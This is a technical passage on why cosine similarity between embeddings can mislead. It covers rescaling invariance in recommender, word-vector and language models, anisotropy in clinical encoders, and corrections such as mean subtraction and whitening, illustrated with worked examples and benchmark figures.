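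Take the note "No evidence of tumour. History of pneumonia. Father had myocardial infarction." Rules of this kind turn it into three entries:

| Finding | Status |
|---|---|
| Tumour | Absent |
| Pneumonia | Past |
| Myocardial infarction | In a relative |

If a disease's status (present or negated) is recorded separately from its name, a researcher can use cosine similarity to match "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" and still exclude patients recorded as not having had one from a count of heart attacks. If a single cosine compares whole sentences, a low score could mean either a different disease or a different status.

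The rules can miss a negation that is phrased unusually or is far from the finding. "The lungs are clear" rules out several diseases without naming any of them, so there is no term to mark. But a person can read and correct the rule that caused an error, which is much harder to do with a vector of several hundred numbers.

Detecting the object and applying the negation as separate steps also helps in image search. For "no X", Alshehri and colleagues had CLIP estimate the probability p that a photograph contained X, then used 1 − p as the score. Photographs without the object scored higher than those with it 89% of the time, compared with 11% for the ordinary search. They extended the method to phrases with "and", "or" and "neither" and tested it on 1,100 choices between two captions. It was right 85.5% of the time, while the best retrained version of CLIP reached 73.2%. Accuracy was 90.4%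 when CLIP was good at detecting the objects and 76.0% when it was poor, because the method cannot correct for CLIP failing to recognise an object.

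## Why rescaling can change cosines without changing predictions

Two copies of a model can make identical predictions and still give different cosines for the same two terms. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for simple models that recommend items to users. Such a model has a vector for each user and each item, and it predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Training adjusts the vectors until these dot products match the users' past choices. It never compares two items with each other, but people often use the cosines between item vectors to find similar items.

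The same model could predict diagnoses for patients. In this invented example, each patient and each diagnosis has a vector of two numbers, and a patient's predicted score for a diagnosis is the dot product of the two vectors.

| Version | Diagnosis 1 | Diagnosis 2 | Cosine between diagnoses | Patient | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 |
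| First axis stretched | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 |
| Second axis stretched | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 |

Multiplying one axis of the diagnosis vectors by three and dividing the same axis of the patient vectors by three leaves every score unchanged. Depending on the scaling, the two diagnoses can therefore look unrelated, similar or nearly opposite, and no one could tell from patient data which version is right.

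In matrix form, the predictions are XABᵀ. X records which items each user chose, the rows of B are the item vectors, and the rows of XA are the user vectors. Let D be a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each column by its own number. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ gives

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ,

so the predictions stay the same while the cosines between the rows of B change. Stark (2015), in *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems*, had already pointed out that such a change can turn an angle near 0 into one near 90 degrees. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are less than one degree apart, but stretching the second axis a thousandfold moves them 84 degrees apart. Steck and colleagues found an even stranger case. If the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one permitted choice of D makes the cosine between every two different items exactly 0.

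### How regularisation affects the scaling

Regularisation is a penalty on large numbers that discourages a model from fitting accidents in its training data. Steck and colleagues compared two common forms:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first formula penalises only the product ABᵀ, which D does not change, so every scaling is equally good.

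The second formula penalises the user and item vectors separately, which determines the scaling. Suppose that on one axis the users' squared entries add up to 16 and the items' to 1, for a total of 17. Halving the users' entries and doubling the items' does not change the predictions but lowers the total to 4 + 4 = 8. Any other factor gives a higher total, so training converges to this scaling. The solution can still rotate, but rotation does not affect cosines.

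Cosines may not be meaningful even when they are unique. Stark notes that two penalties can each produce a single solution, yet the two solutions can differ in which users are close together. Steck and colleagues also leave open whether the scaling produced by the second penalty is the best one for measuring similarity. In earlier experiments that they cite, the first penalty gave more accurate predictions, so choosing a model by accuracy may favour the one with arbitrary cosines.

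Steck and colleagues illustrated the problem with simulated data, where the true groups are known. They assigned 1,000 items to five clusters and generated choices for 20,000 users, each with their own preferences among the clusters. They then trained models with 50 numbers per vector. From the model with the first penalty, they drew three maps of the cosines between items, each with a different permitted scaling. These maps looked very different, even though the researchers had avoided extreme scalings. The model with the second penalty produced a single map. The researchers compared the maps by eye and did not score how well each one recovered the clusters.

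### Word vectors

Word2vec also predicts from dot products between a word's vector and the vectors of possible neighbours. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, showed that word2vec and a similar method, GloVe, allow a wider range of transformations than D. Any invertible matrix can transform the word vectors without changing the predictions, as long as its inverse transforms the neighbour vectors, so the axes can tilt as well as stretch. For vectors of 300 numbers, this leaves 45,149 independent ways to change the cosines.

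The researchers measured the effect on WordSim-353, a set of English word pairs with human similarity ratings. The table gives the rank correlation between cosines and ratings.

| Vectors | As trained | Equal spread in all directions | Axes rescaled to fit the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| word2vec | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |

With the vectors as trained, word2vec leads by about 0.10. The lead almost disappears when both sets of vectors are rescaled to have equal spread in all directions, although this change does not worsen either method's result on its own training objective. The results in the last column are too optimistic for other words, because Carrington and colleagues tuned 300 scales on the same 353 pairs they tested on.

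The scaling that training produces does not seem to be random. The original GloVe vectors scored better than most of 1,000 randomly rescaled versions. Those versions were easy to outscore, however, because some of the random scales were close to zero and nearly erased an axis.

### The last layer of a language model

Steck and colleagues analysed only linear models, but they expect deep models to have similar or worse problems. In a language model, how freely embeddings can be rescaled without changing predictions depends on the layer.

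There is a lot of freedom at the output. The model has an output vector u(y) for every token y, stored in a table called the output matrix. If h is the final hidden state, the probability that y comes next is

P(y | h) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σₖ exp(h · u(k)).

This has the same form as word2vec's formula, so stretching the final hidden states and shrinking the output vectors to match changes no probability.

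Many real models contain a scaling of this kind. Just before the output, they apply a step called RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Removing these scales from RMSNorm and multiplying them into the output matrix instead does not change the output. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) does this as one step in a method for shrinking language models.

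Folding the learned scales into the output matrix can change the cosines a great deal. Suppose two hidden states are (1, 1) and (1, −1) after the normalization layer's division, and the scales are 3 and 1. The final vectors are then (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Folding the scales into the output matrix leaves the final vectors at (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. A researcher who reports a cosine from "the final layer" therefore needs to say whether the vectors include the scales.

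Adding the same vector to every output vector also leaves predictions unchanged, because it changes every token's score by the same amount, which cancels out in the formula. But it can change cosines. Adding (10, 10) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.995, because both vectors then point in nearly the same direction.

### Why inner layers have less freedom

In most current chatbot models, each layer normalises the hidden state, computes something from it and adds the result back to the hidden state. Because of this normalisation, a matrix in the next layer cannot undo the effect of stretching one axis. Stretching the first axis threefold turns (1, 0) into (3, 0), but dividing by the root mean square gives (1.41, 0) in both cases. The state (0, 1) does not change, so the next layer needs no correction for either state. But (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), which normalises to (1.34,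 0.45) instead of (1, 1) and does need correcting. No single matrix can leave the first two states unchanged and also correct the third.

Rotating the hidden states can leave the output unchanged because rotation preserves length, so normalisation divides by the same number as before and the next layer can rotate the result back. Ashkboos and colleagues proved that rotating all the hidden states of such a model has no effect on its output, once the learned scales are folded into the neighbouring matrices. *ARO* (2026) explains that the input embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must share one rotation, because each layer adds its result to the same running vector. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that normalisation also cancels the effect of multiplying every hidden state by a single number, and neither this scaling nor the rotation changes cosines.

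Some models use LayerNorm, an older method that first subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that adding the same number to every entry therefore does not change LayerNorm's output. For example, the vectors (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) have a cosine of −1. Adding 3 to every entry gives (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.86, but LayerNorm produces the same two outputs for both pairs. A researcher can avoid this problem by subtracting each vector's average from its entries before computing the cosine.

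The other exception is in the attention step, where a layer selects which earlier tokens to use. The layer takes dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and these products stay the same if one set stretches while the other shrinks to match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that cosines between two keys or two queries do not describe what the model computes. This stretching does not change the hidden states.

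Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of numbers, so its cosines are facts about that model even if an equivalent model would have different ones. But they say that researchers must show that the cosines stay similar across training runs before drawing wider conclusions. Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier made this kind of check when they trained their clinical vectors ten times, and most concepts' neighbours failed it.

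### Choosing a geometry for the output

If the ordinary dot product between output vectors is arbitrary, another inner product may be better. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a "causal inner product", which puts the directions for concepts that can vary independently at right angles. Language and gender can vary independently, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", so their directions should be at right angles.

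To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says nothing about its value on the other. This leads to the formula

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b,

where a and b are differences between output vectors and C is the covariance matrix of all output vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction. Dividing by the spread undoes any stretching. If a matrix M transforms every output vector, C becomes MCMᵀ, and

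(Ma)ᵀ(MCMᵀ)⁻¹(Mb) = aᵀC⁻¹b.

In the earlier example, stretching changed (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 1) and (3, −1). If the output vectors had variance 1 along both axes before stretching, they now have variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The new product is 3×3/9 − 1×1/1 = 0, the same as before.

The right-angle condition still leaves one free number in the formula for each dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 for simplicity, without a principle for choosing that value.

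They tested the formula on LLaMA-2 7B, an open model, with 27 concepts such as verb forms, gender and language. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as two verb forms. They then added the direction for "male to female" to the model's final vectors. This made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but hardly changed the likelihood of "King" relative to "king".

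The right angles are weak evidence. The critique *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* applied the same correction to another model, Gemma-2B, and found that almost everything came out nearly at right angles, including joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions, and categories made of random objects. Even untrained output vectors showed the pattern. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so nearly right angles should be expected. The experiment with "queen" is more convincing because it measured a change in the model's output.

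The proposal is also limited in practice for clinical terms, because it compares output vectors, which belong to single tokens, and many diagnoses consist of several tokens. It does not cover the hidden states of inner layers either.

All three researchers behind the proposal went further in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which argues that no single flat geometry is enough for the final layer. The paper measures how far apart two hidden states are by how much the resulting probabilities differ. Rescaling cannot affect this measure because it does not affect the probabilities.

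For recommender models, Steck and colleagues similarly suggest computing cosines between users' lists of predicted scores. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) also compares two sets of word vectors by the co-occurrence probabilities they predict. These methods avoid arbitrary scaling, but they count two diagnoses as close if the model makes similar predictions from them, even if their vectors are far apart.

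### Vectors of unit length

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that Steck and colleagues blame the cosine for a problem caused by training. If every item vector must have length 1 throughout training, stretching an axis will generally break this rule, so the scaling is no longer arbitrary. Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed the directions. For example, shortening (3, 1) and (3, −1) to length 1 leaves their cosine at 0.8.

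This argument covers most embedding models, including CLIP and the sentence-transformers family, which are trained on unit-length vectors. Bouhsine agrees that the warning still applies to recommender models trained on plain dot products and to deep networks in which several kinds of regularisation act on different layers.

The proof, however, has a gap. It says that if an item vector b has length 1 both before and after each axis i is multiplied by sᵢ, then

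Σᵢ (sᵢ² − 1)bᵢ² = 0.

Bouhsine concludes that b must be zero on every axis whose scale has changed. But the sum can have both positive and negative terms, which can cancel out.

The unit vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first axis by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 changes the squared entries of each vector from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25, which still add up to 1. Both vectors keep their length, but their cosine is now 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Dividing the user vectors by the same scales keeps every prediction the same, so the unit-length rule does not prevent rescaling from changing cosines without changing predictions.

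A third item rules this out if it lies off the two diagonals. For example, the vector (1, 0) would grow to length 1.22. The claim therefore holds when enough items point in sufficiently varied directions. For vectors of k numbers, ruling out every stretching of the axes takes at least k such items. Ruling out every invertible matrix, including those that tilt the axes, takes at least k(k + 1)/2, or 295,296 for vectors of 768 numbers. SapBERT's 9.7 million training entries far exceed this, but their number alone does not guarantee enough variety.

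Even where unit length removes the freedom to rescale, cosine similarity does not measure medical meaning. The sentence-transformers models MiniLM and MPNet place "evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour" close together because of what they learned, not because of arbitrary scaling.

### Input embeddings, hidden states and embedding models

Cosines between word2vec or GloVe vectors depend partly on a scaling that the training objective does not determine, so small differences in cosine from one set of vectors to another mean little. Cosines between a current language model's input embeddings are much better defined. These embeddings feed directly into the first layer, so they can only be rotated or resized together without changing predictions, apart from an added constant that LayerNorm ignores. The output vectors can still be stretched, so the input and output tables are not interchangeable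 unless the model uses one table for both.

Cosines between hidden states are safest in the inner layers, for the same reason. At the last layer, a researcher can take the vectors before the final normalisation applies its learned scales. With RMSNorm, these vectors have the same directions as the last layer's output, so their cosines are comparable with those from earlier layers.

Embedding models such as SapBERT and BioLORD are trained with a contrastive loss that includes the cosine, so rescaling the vectors would usually change the loss. But the loss directly constrains only the cosines between vectors compared in training, which excludes hidden states from an earlier layer of BioLORD. Even at BioLORD's output, training compared names with descriptions, so the cosine between two drug names is an indirect result of how each name relates to the descriptions.

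## Why unrelated clinical texts can have high cosines

*Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (Mikkelsen, 2026) measured the average cosine between two randomly chosen clinical documents for a range of models. The average was 0.958 for BioBERT but only 0.300 for BioLORD. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore below average in BioBERT and far above average in BioLORD.

This crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions is usually called anisotropy. It arises when all of a model's vectors have a large component in common, and it does not depend on arbitrary rescaling.

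### The effect of a shared offset

If two unrelated terms have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), their cosine is 0 because the vectors are at right angles. Adding the same offset, (0, 0, 3), to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). The dot product is now 3 × 3 = 9 and both lengths are √10, so the cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. Subtracting the offset returns the cosine to 0.

More generally, if two vectors of length 1 have cosine c, an offset of length m at right angles to both changes their cosine to

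(c + m²) / (1 + m²).

With an offset of length 3, cosines that ranged from −1 to 1 now range from 0.8 to 1. A cosine of 0.8, for example, becomes 0.98.

The order of the pairs stays the same in this example, so a search would still return the same results. The order can change if the vectors differ in length. Suppose two related terms have a cosine of 0.6 and vectors of length 3 before the offset. Afterwards their cosine is (9 × 0.6 + 9)/(9 + 9) = 0.8, lower than the unrelated pair's 0.9.

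The average cosine also indicates how large the shared component is. Mikkelsen scaled every document vector to length 1, so the average cosine over many pairs is almost exactly the squared length of the mean vector. BioBERT's mean document vector therefore has a length of about 0.98. On average, the part of a document vector that differs from the mean accounts for only about 4% of its squared length.

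### Where the offset comes from

Researchers have proposed several causes, mainly token frequency, a shared table for input and output, and attention.

The token-frequency explanation starts with how a model learns to predict the next token. Each training step moves the correct token's output vector towards the hidden state and all other output vectors away from it. Rare tokens are hardly ever correct, so nearly all updates push their vectors away from hidden states, often in similar directions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) describes supporting evidence from Biś and colleagues, who found that subtracting the average vector left the vectors spread almost evenly in all directions.

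Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed that plain gradient updates do not by themselves move the average of the token vectors. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. The updates are then proportional to 0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, where h is the model's hidden state. These add up to zero, so the individual vectors move but their mean does not.

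Adam, the method most developers use to adjust a model's weights, breaks this balance by taking larger steps for rare tokens. If it doubles the third token's step, the sum becomes 0.5h − 0.3h − 0.4h = −0.2h, and the mean shifts.

To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in whether Adam used a common step size for all token embeddings. In their smaller models, the mean embedding was 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as a typical embedding with ordinary Adam, and 0.01 to 0.03 times as long with the common step size. The correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings, on a scale of 100, was 3 to 16 with ordinary Adam and 55 to 58 with the common step size. This is strong evidence about embedding tables, but the experiment did not measure hidden states in deeper layers.

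Many models use one table both to look up input embeddings and to score possible next tokens, so any drift in the output vectors also moves the input embeddings. Mikkelsen cites a 2024 paper by Machina and Mercer that attributes anisotropy to such tied tables. But Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk assumed a tied table in their analysis, and changing the step sizes was enough to remove nearly all of the offset. Tying therefore does not seem to create the drift by itself.

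Godey and colleagues instead suggest that attention causes the high cosines. They tested models that read characters or bytes, where rare word pieces should matter less, and found high average cosines in at least one layer of each. Most of the speech and image models with attention also had them, while most convolutional image networks did not. When the researchers added an offset to the inputs of an untrained BERT layer, its attention concentrated more on a few tokens. They suggest that training favours this sharp attention and produces the offset as a result.

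There are exceptions in both directions. Two of the image models with attention had low average cosines, while Mamba, a language model without attention, can have extremely high ones. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba on ten sentences about unrelated topics such as cats and quantum mechanics. The average cosine was 0.9999 between the model's final internal states and 0.453 between averages of its token outputs. So anisotropy does not require attention, and the choice of pooling can greatly change its degree.

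The explanations can all be partly right because they mostly concern different vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) also cautions against treating anisotropy purely as a defect. Vectors that form clusters cannot always be spread evenly in all directions, and concentrating on a few directions may help a model generalise.

Anisotropy also varies widely between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six large language models and measured about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as in the next highest.

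### Average cosines in clinical models

Mikkelsen tested 11 models in 13 configurations on three sets of 100 documents: medical transcriptions, published case reports and notes written by a language model. For each set, GPT-4o generated 100 keyword queries and 100 natural-language queries from information about the documents. Each query had one correct document. At every layer, Mikkelsen ranked the documents by their cosine with the query and measured the average cosine of 10,000 random document pairs.

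The table gives final-layer results for eight configurations. The retrieval score is the mean reciprocal rank, with a document outside the top ten counting as 0.

| Configuration | Trained for retrieval | Average cosine of random documents | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | No | 0.974 | 0.52 |
| BioBERT | No | 0.958 | 0.40 |
| ClinicalBERT | No | 0.930 | 0.23 |
| BERT | No | 0.926 | 0.25 |
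| E5-Mistral, average pooling, no instruction | Yes | 0.751 | 0.66 |
| Nomic, no task prefix | Yes | 0.638 | 0.86 |
| E5-Mistral, last token, with instruction | Yes | 0.546 | 0.32 |
| BioLORD | Yes | 0.300 | 0.80 |

All three encoders without retrieval training averaged above 0.92. The three configurations below 0.65 all had retrieval training, but most of the other retrieval-trained configurations fell between 0.65 and 0.92.

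A low average cosine does not guarantee good retrieval. E5-Mistral had a lower average cosine with its recommended settings than with average pooling and no instruction, but it retrieved much less accurately. Mikkelsen found that the participation ratio usually tracked retrieval more closely than average cosine did across a model's layers. This ratio estimates how many directions the vectors effectively use. If they vary equally in k directions and not at all in others, the ratio is k.

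The results also changed sharply from layer to layer. BGE, a general embedding model, scored 0.40 for retrieval at layer 1, 0.11 at layer 4 and 0.87 at the final layer. Mikkelsen's figures show a deep dip in the chatbot-type models, although the paper describes them as improving steadily with depth. Phi-3-mini fell from 0.55 at the input to 0.03 at layer 12, then recovered to 0.52. This fits *shape of learning*, a summary of experiments on such models by the research institute AIRI, which reports anisotropy close to 1 in the middle layers and lower values at both ends. The inner layers leave less room for arbitrary rescaling, but their cosines can still be hard to interpret because the vectors are so crowded together.

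A companion benchmark, Mikkelsen's *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2026), used 500 documents per set. On the transcriptions, the average cosine between random pairs was 0.950 for BioBERT, 0.905 for ClinicalBERT, 0.671 for BGE and 0.248 for BioLORD. With keyword queries, their retrieval scores were 0.165, 0.129, 0.759 and 0.581, in the same order. BGE retrieved better than BioLORD despite its much higher average cosine.

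The benchmark's main finding was that the documents and the form of the query affected scores about as much as the model did. On case reports, BioLORD scored 0.225 with keyword queries but 0.884 with natural-language queries. The natural-language queries were mostly opening sentences copied from the documents, so BioLORD would probably score lower on questions that clinicians write themselves.

### Training objective or medical domain

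Training on medical text might cause the crowding, since BioBERT has a high average cosine. Mikkelsen compared models with similar architectures to check whether the training objective explained the crowding better.

- BERT and BGE share an architecture, but only BGE had retrieval training. They scored 0.25 and 0.87 for retrieval.
- BioMistral and E5-Mistral are both based on Mistral-7B. BioMistral, trained further on medical text, scored 0.42. E5-Mistral, trained for retrieval, scored 0.66 with average pooling.
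- BioBERT and BioLORD are both medical models, but only BioLORD had retrieval training. They scored 0.40 and 0.80.

Neither BioBERT nor ordinary BERT was trained for retrieval, and both had average cosines above 0.92, with or without medical text.

No pair of models differs only in its training objective. BGE and BERT may also differ in their training data, BioMistral and E5-Mistral also differ in domain, and BioLORD and BioBERT also differ in architecture. Statistical tests showed that the two models in each pair differed in how retrieval changed with depth, but not which difference between the models was responsible. The evidence favours the training objective over the medical domain as the explanation, but does not prove it.

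Contrastive training, which BioLORD uses, may remove a shared offset because the offset raises the training loss. This loss depends on the differences between the cosines of right and wrong matches, and a shared offset makes these differences smaller. In the earlier example, "aspirin" had cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 with three descriptions, and the loss was 0.13. An offset of length 3 would change the cosines to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.91 and raise the loss to 0.84. Ordinary word prediction does not compare whole texts, so its loss does not directly penalize an offset.

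### Fixed thresholds

Because of this crowding, a threshold that ignores the average cosine between unrelated terms can make them look like synonyms. *SHIELD* (Alili, McKane and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides from radiology reports whether patients with cancer in their bones need an orthopaedic specialist. A language model generated an explanation for each decision. The researchers compared 199 terms from these explanations with 74 terms supplied by an orthopaedic expert and found only 13 on both lists.

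For the remaining terms, they computed cosines with BioBERT and labelled pairs above 0.9 as likely synonyms, those from 0.75 to 0.9 as related, and those below 0.75 as likely unrelated. "Femoral head" and "femur" scored 0.944, so they count as likely synonyms under this scheme, although the femoral head is only the ball at the top of the femur.

Mikkelsen used the same version of BioBERT and found an average cosine of 0.958 for random documents, which is higher than this score. But documents and short terms are not directly comparable, because averaging many tokens keeps their shared offset while their differences tend to cancel out.

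If each token has the toy offset of length 3 plus a part of length 1 at right angles to the offset and to every other token's part, two unrelated tokens have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.90. The cosine is 9/9.5 = 0.95 for two unrelated terms of two tokens each, and 9/9.01 = 0.999 for two unrelated documents of 100 tokens each. The average for random orthopaedic terms in BioBERT is therefore probably below 0.958.

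Noori and colleagues found that cosines between SNOMED CT concepts clustered around 0.75 in models such as BioBERT. Manoranjan and colleagues found a BioBERT cosine of only 0.60 between "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack", which would count as likely unrelated under the orthopaedic thresholds. Using those thresholds can therefore mean treating a part and its whole as synonyms but not two names for the same disease. Differences in pooling may explain some of the gap between the studies.

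Alili and colleagues could check their thresholds with data they already have. They computed cosines for all 11,346 pairs between the 61 terms unique to the expert and the 186 unique to the language model. Presumably, most of these pairs are not synonyms. If many of the non-synonyms also score above 0.9, that threshold is too low. The paper's heatmap shows only 30 selected pairs, so readers can't use it to check this.

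### Word frequency

A word's frequency in the training text can also distort its cosines. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied this in BERT in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, using about 5,400 pairs of sentences that contain the same word. The word has the same meaning in some pairs ("avoid the company of gamblers" and "avoided the ball") and different meanings in others ("carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well").

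A cosine threshold of 0.8 best separated pairs with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold. Frequent words still had lower cosines after the researchers accounted for how many meanings each word has. A second dataset, which also compares different words, showed the same pattern.

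Zhou and colleagues then took ten mentions of each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing each word's ten vectors. The radius tended to be larger for more frequent words, with a correlation of 0.62 between radius and log frequency. The vectors for a rare word therefore tend to lie closer together, perhaps because the word appeared in too few training contexts for the model to learn how its meaning varies.

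If this holds for medical terms, two mentions of a rare disease could have a high cosine simply because the disease is rare. Two mentions of "diabetes" could score lower even when they mean the same thing. A single threshold would then be too lenient for rare diseases and too strict for common ones. The effect may not carry over, though, because the experiments used ordinary English words and tokenisers often split rare disease names into pieces that are common elsewhere.

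Different rare words may lie far apart. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes research on BERT in which frequent words lay close together near the origin, while rare words were scattered farther out. Mentions of a rare disease may therefore be tightly grouped but have no reliable neighbours among other terms.

Differences in word frequency can also lower the cosine between synonyms. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that, in older word vectors, words of similar frequency had higher cosines than their meanings justified. This could raise the cosine of "paludism" with other rare words and lower its cosine with its common synonym "malaria".

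Simple corrections for word frequency may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a linear model that predicted human similarity ratings from cosines, the share of variation it explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) reports that a later method, which adjusts the length of each word's vector according to its frequency, corrects the underestimation of similarity for frequent words.

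### Subtracting the mean

The simplest correction for a shared offset is to subtract the average vector before computing cosines. *Kronecker Embeddings* does this throughout its measurements, following a 2018 method by Mu and Viswanath that also removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most, because these reflect word frequency more than meaning.

A shared offset does not affect measures that subtract averages as part of the calculation. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) makes this point about a measure based on Pearson's correlation. But the offset can change the nearest neighbours found by cosine.

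The average must come from a large and suitable reference set. If a researcher averages only two different vectors and subtracts that average from each, the results always point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 even for perfect synonyms. In the offset example, subtracting the offset gives the correct cosine of 0, but subtracting the average of the two vectors gives −1.

The reference set also determines which features count as shared. An average over chest X-ray reports includes features common to all such reports, so subtracting it removes some information about the chest along with the offset. This may help distinguish one chest report from another, but it would be poor for comparing chest reports with knee reports.

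### Whitening

Whitening subtracts the average and then equalises the spread in all directions. Mikkelsen used the formula

x′ = W(x − μ) / ‖W(x − μ)‖, with W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ.

Here x is a vector, and μ is the average document vector. The columns of U are the directions in which the documents vary independently, and Λ contains the variance along each. I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. W divides the component along each direction by the square root of its variance plus ε. This stops a direction from dominating the cosine just because the vectors vary more along it, as does the inner product that Park and colleagues proposed for output vectors.

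Mikkelsen fitted μ and W on 80 documents at a time and tested them on the other 20, ranking each correct document among all 100.

| Configuration | Retrieval before | Retrieval after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral, last token, with instruction | 0.32 | 0.62 | +0.304 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.23 | 0.44 | +0.207 |
| BioBERT | 0.40 | 0.59 | +0.196 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | +0.160 |
| E5-Mistral, average pooling, no instruction | 0.66 | 0.73 | +0.066 |
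| BioLORD | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.021 |
| BGE | 0.87 | 0.83 | −0.046 |

In Mikkelsen's results, the five models without retrieval training gained 0.160 to 0.207 from whitening, while the models with retrieval training lost 0.021 to 0.051, except for E5-Mistral, which gained 0.066 to 0.304. Mikkelsen grouped E5-Mistral with the models not trained for retrieval because its vectors responded to whitening in the same way, so the reported range of gains for that group is also 0.066 to 0.304. BioLORD's loss is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.017, so it may be due to chance.

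The losses probably occur because retrieval training makes some directions more important than others, and whitening removes these differences. Whitening also amplifies directions with little variation, which may contain mostly noise. Even after whitening, BioBERT scored well below unmodified BGE, so choosing a suitable model helped more than whitening an unsuitable one.

The size of these effects is uncertain because 80 documents are too few to estimate the spread properly. After centring, their BioBERT vectors vary in at most 79 of 768 directions. The measured variance in the other 689 is zero, so ε alone determines their scaling. With Mikkelsen's ε of 0.00001, whitening multiplies these directions by 316, compared with about 31 for a direction with variance 0.001. Changing ε turned gains into losses, or the reverse, for several models. A hospital with many thousands of documents could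 estimate the spread much better, but would still need to test whether whitening helps on its own records.

### Comparing with random pairs

A researcher can also leave the vectors unchanged and compare a cosine with those of random pairs. Suppose random pairs of orthopaedic terms have an average cosine of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The cosine of 0.944 for "femoral head" and "femur" would be nearly three standard deviations above average. If random pairs instead average 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same cosine would be only 0.7 standard deviations above average.

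Reporting the share of random pairs with a lower cosine is often safer, because cosines near their maximum of 1 seldom follow a bell curve. The random pairs should resemble the terms under study in length, frequency and type of text. For a rare disease, the pairs should use other rare names with a similar number of tokens, embedded in the same way.

This comparison provides a baseline but does not change which pairs rank highest. "Evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour" would still rank above most random pairs.

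## Why nearness does not show that a model uses a concept

A high cosine between "Plaquenil" and "hydroxychloroquine" in a chatbot's hidden states would not show that the chatbot has one concept covering both names, or that it uses such a concept when it answers questions about the drug.

Two phrases with close embeddings may not mean the same thing, because opposite findings can also be close, as with "evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour". Even when two phrases do share a meaning, later layers may ignore what their vectors have in common and respond to a small difference between them. Gallifant and colleagues found something similar when they swapped drug names, where models could match two names without treating them alike.

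### What a later layer reads

Two terms with the vectors a = (0.98, 0.2) and b = (0.98, −0.2) both have a length of almost exactly 1, so their cosine is 0.98² − 0.2² = 0.92. A later layer might multiply each entry by a learned weight and add the results. With weights of 0 and 10, the first term scores 2 and the second scores −2. If the model turns these scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, it gets 88% for the first term and 12% for the second. The scores are opposite because the weight of 0 removes the entry the terms share, leaving only the one where they differ.

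A layer can also give the same output for two vectors with low cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, but a layer that adds the two entries gives both a score of 1.

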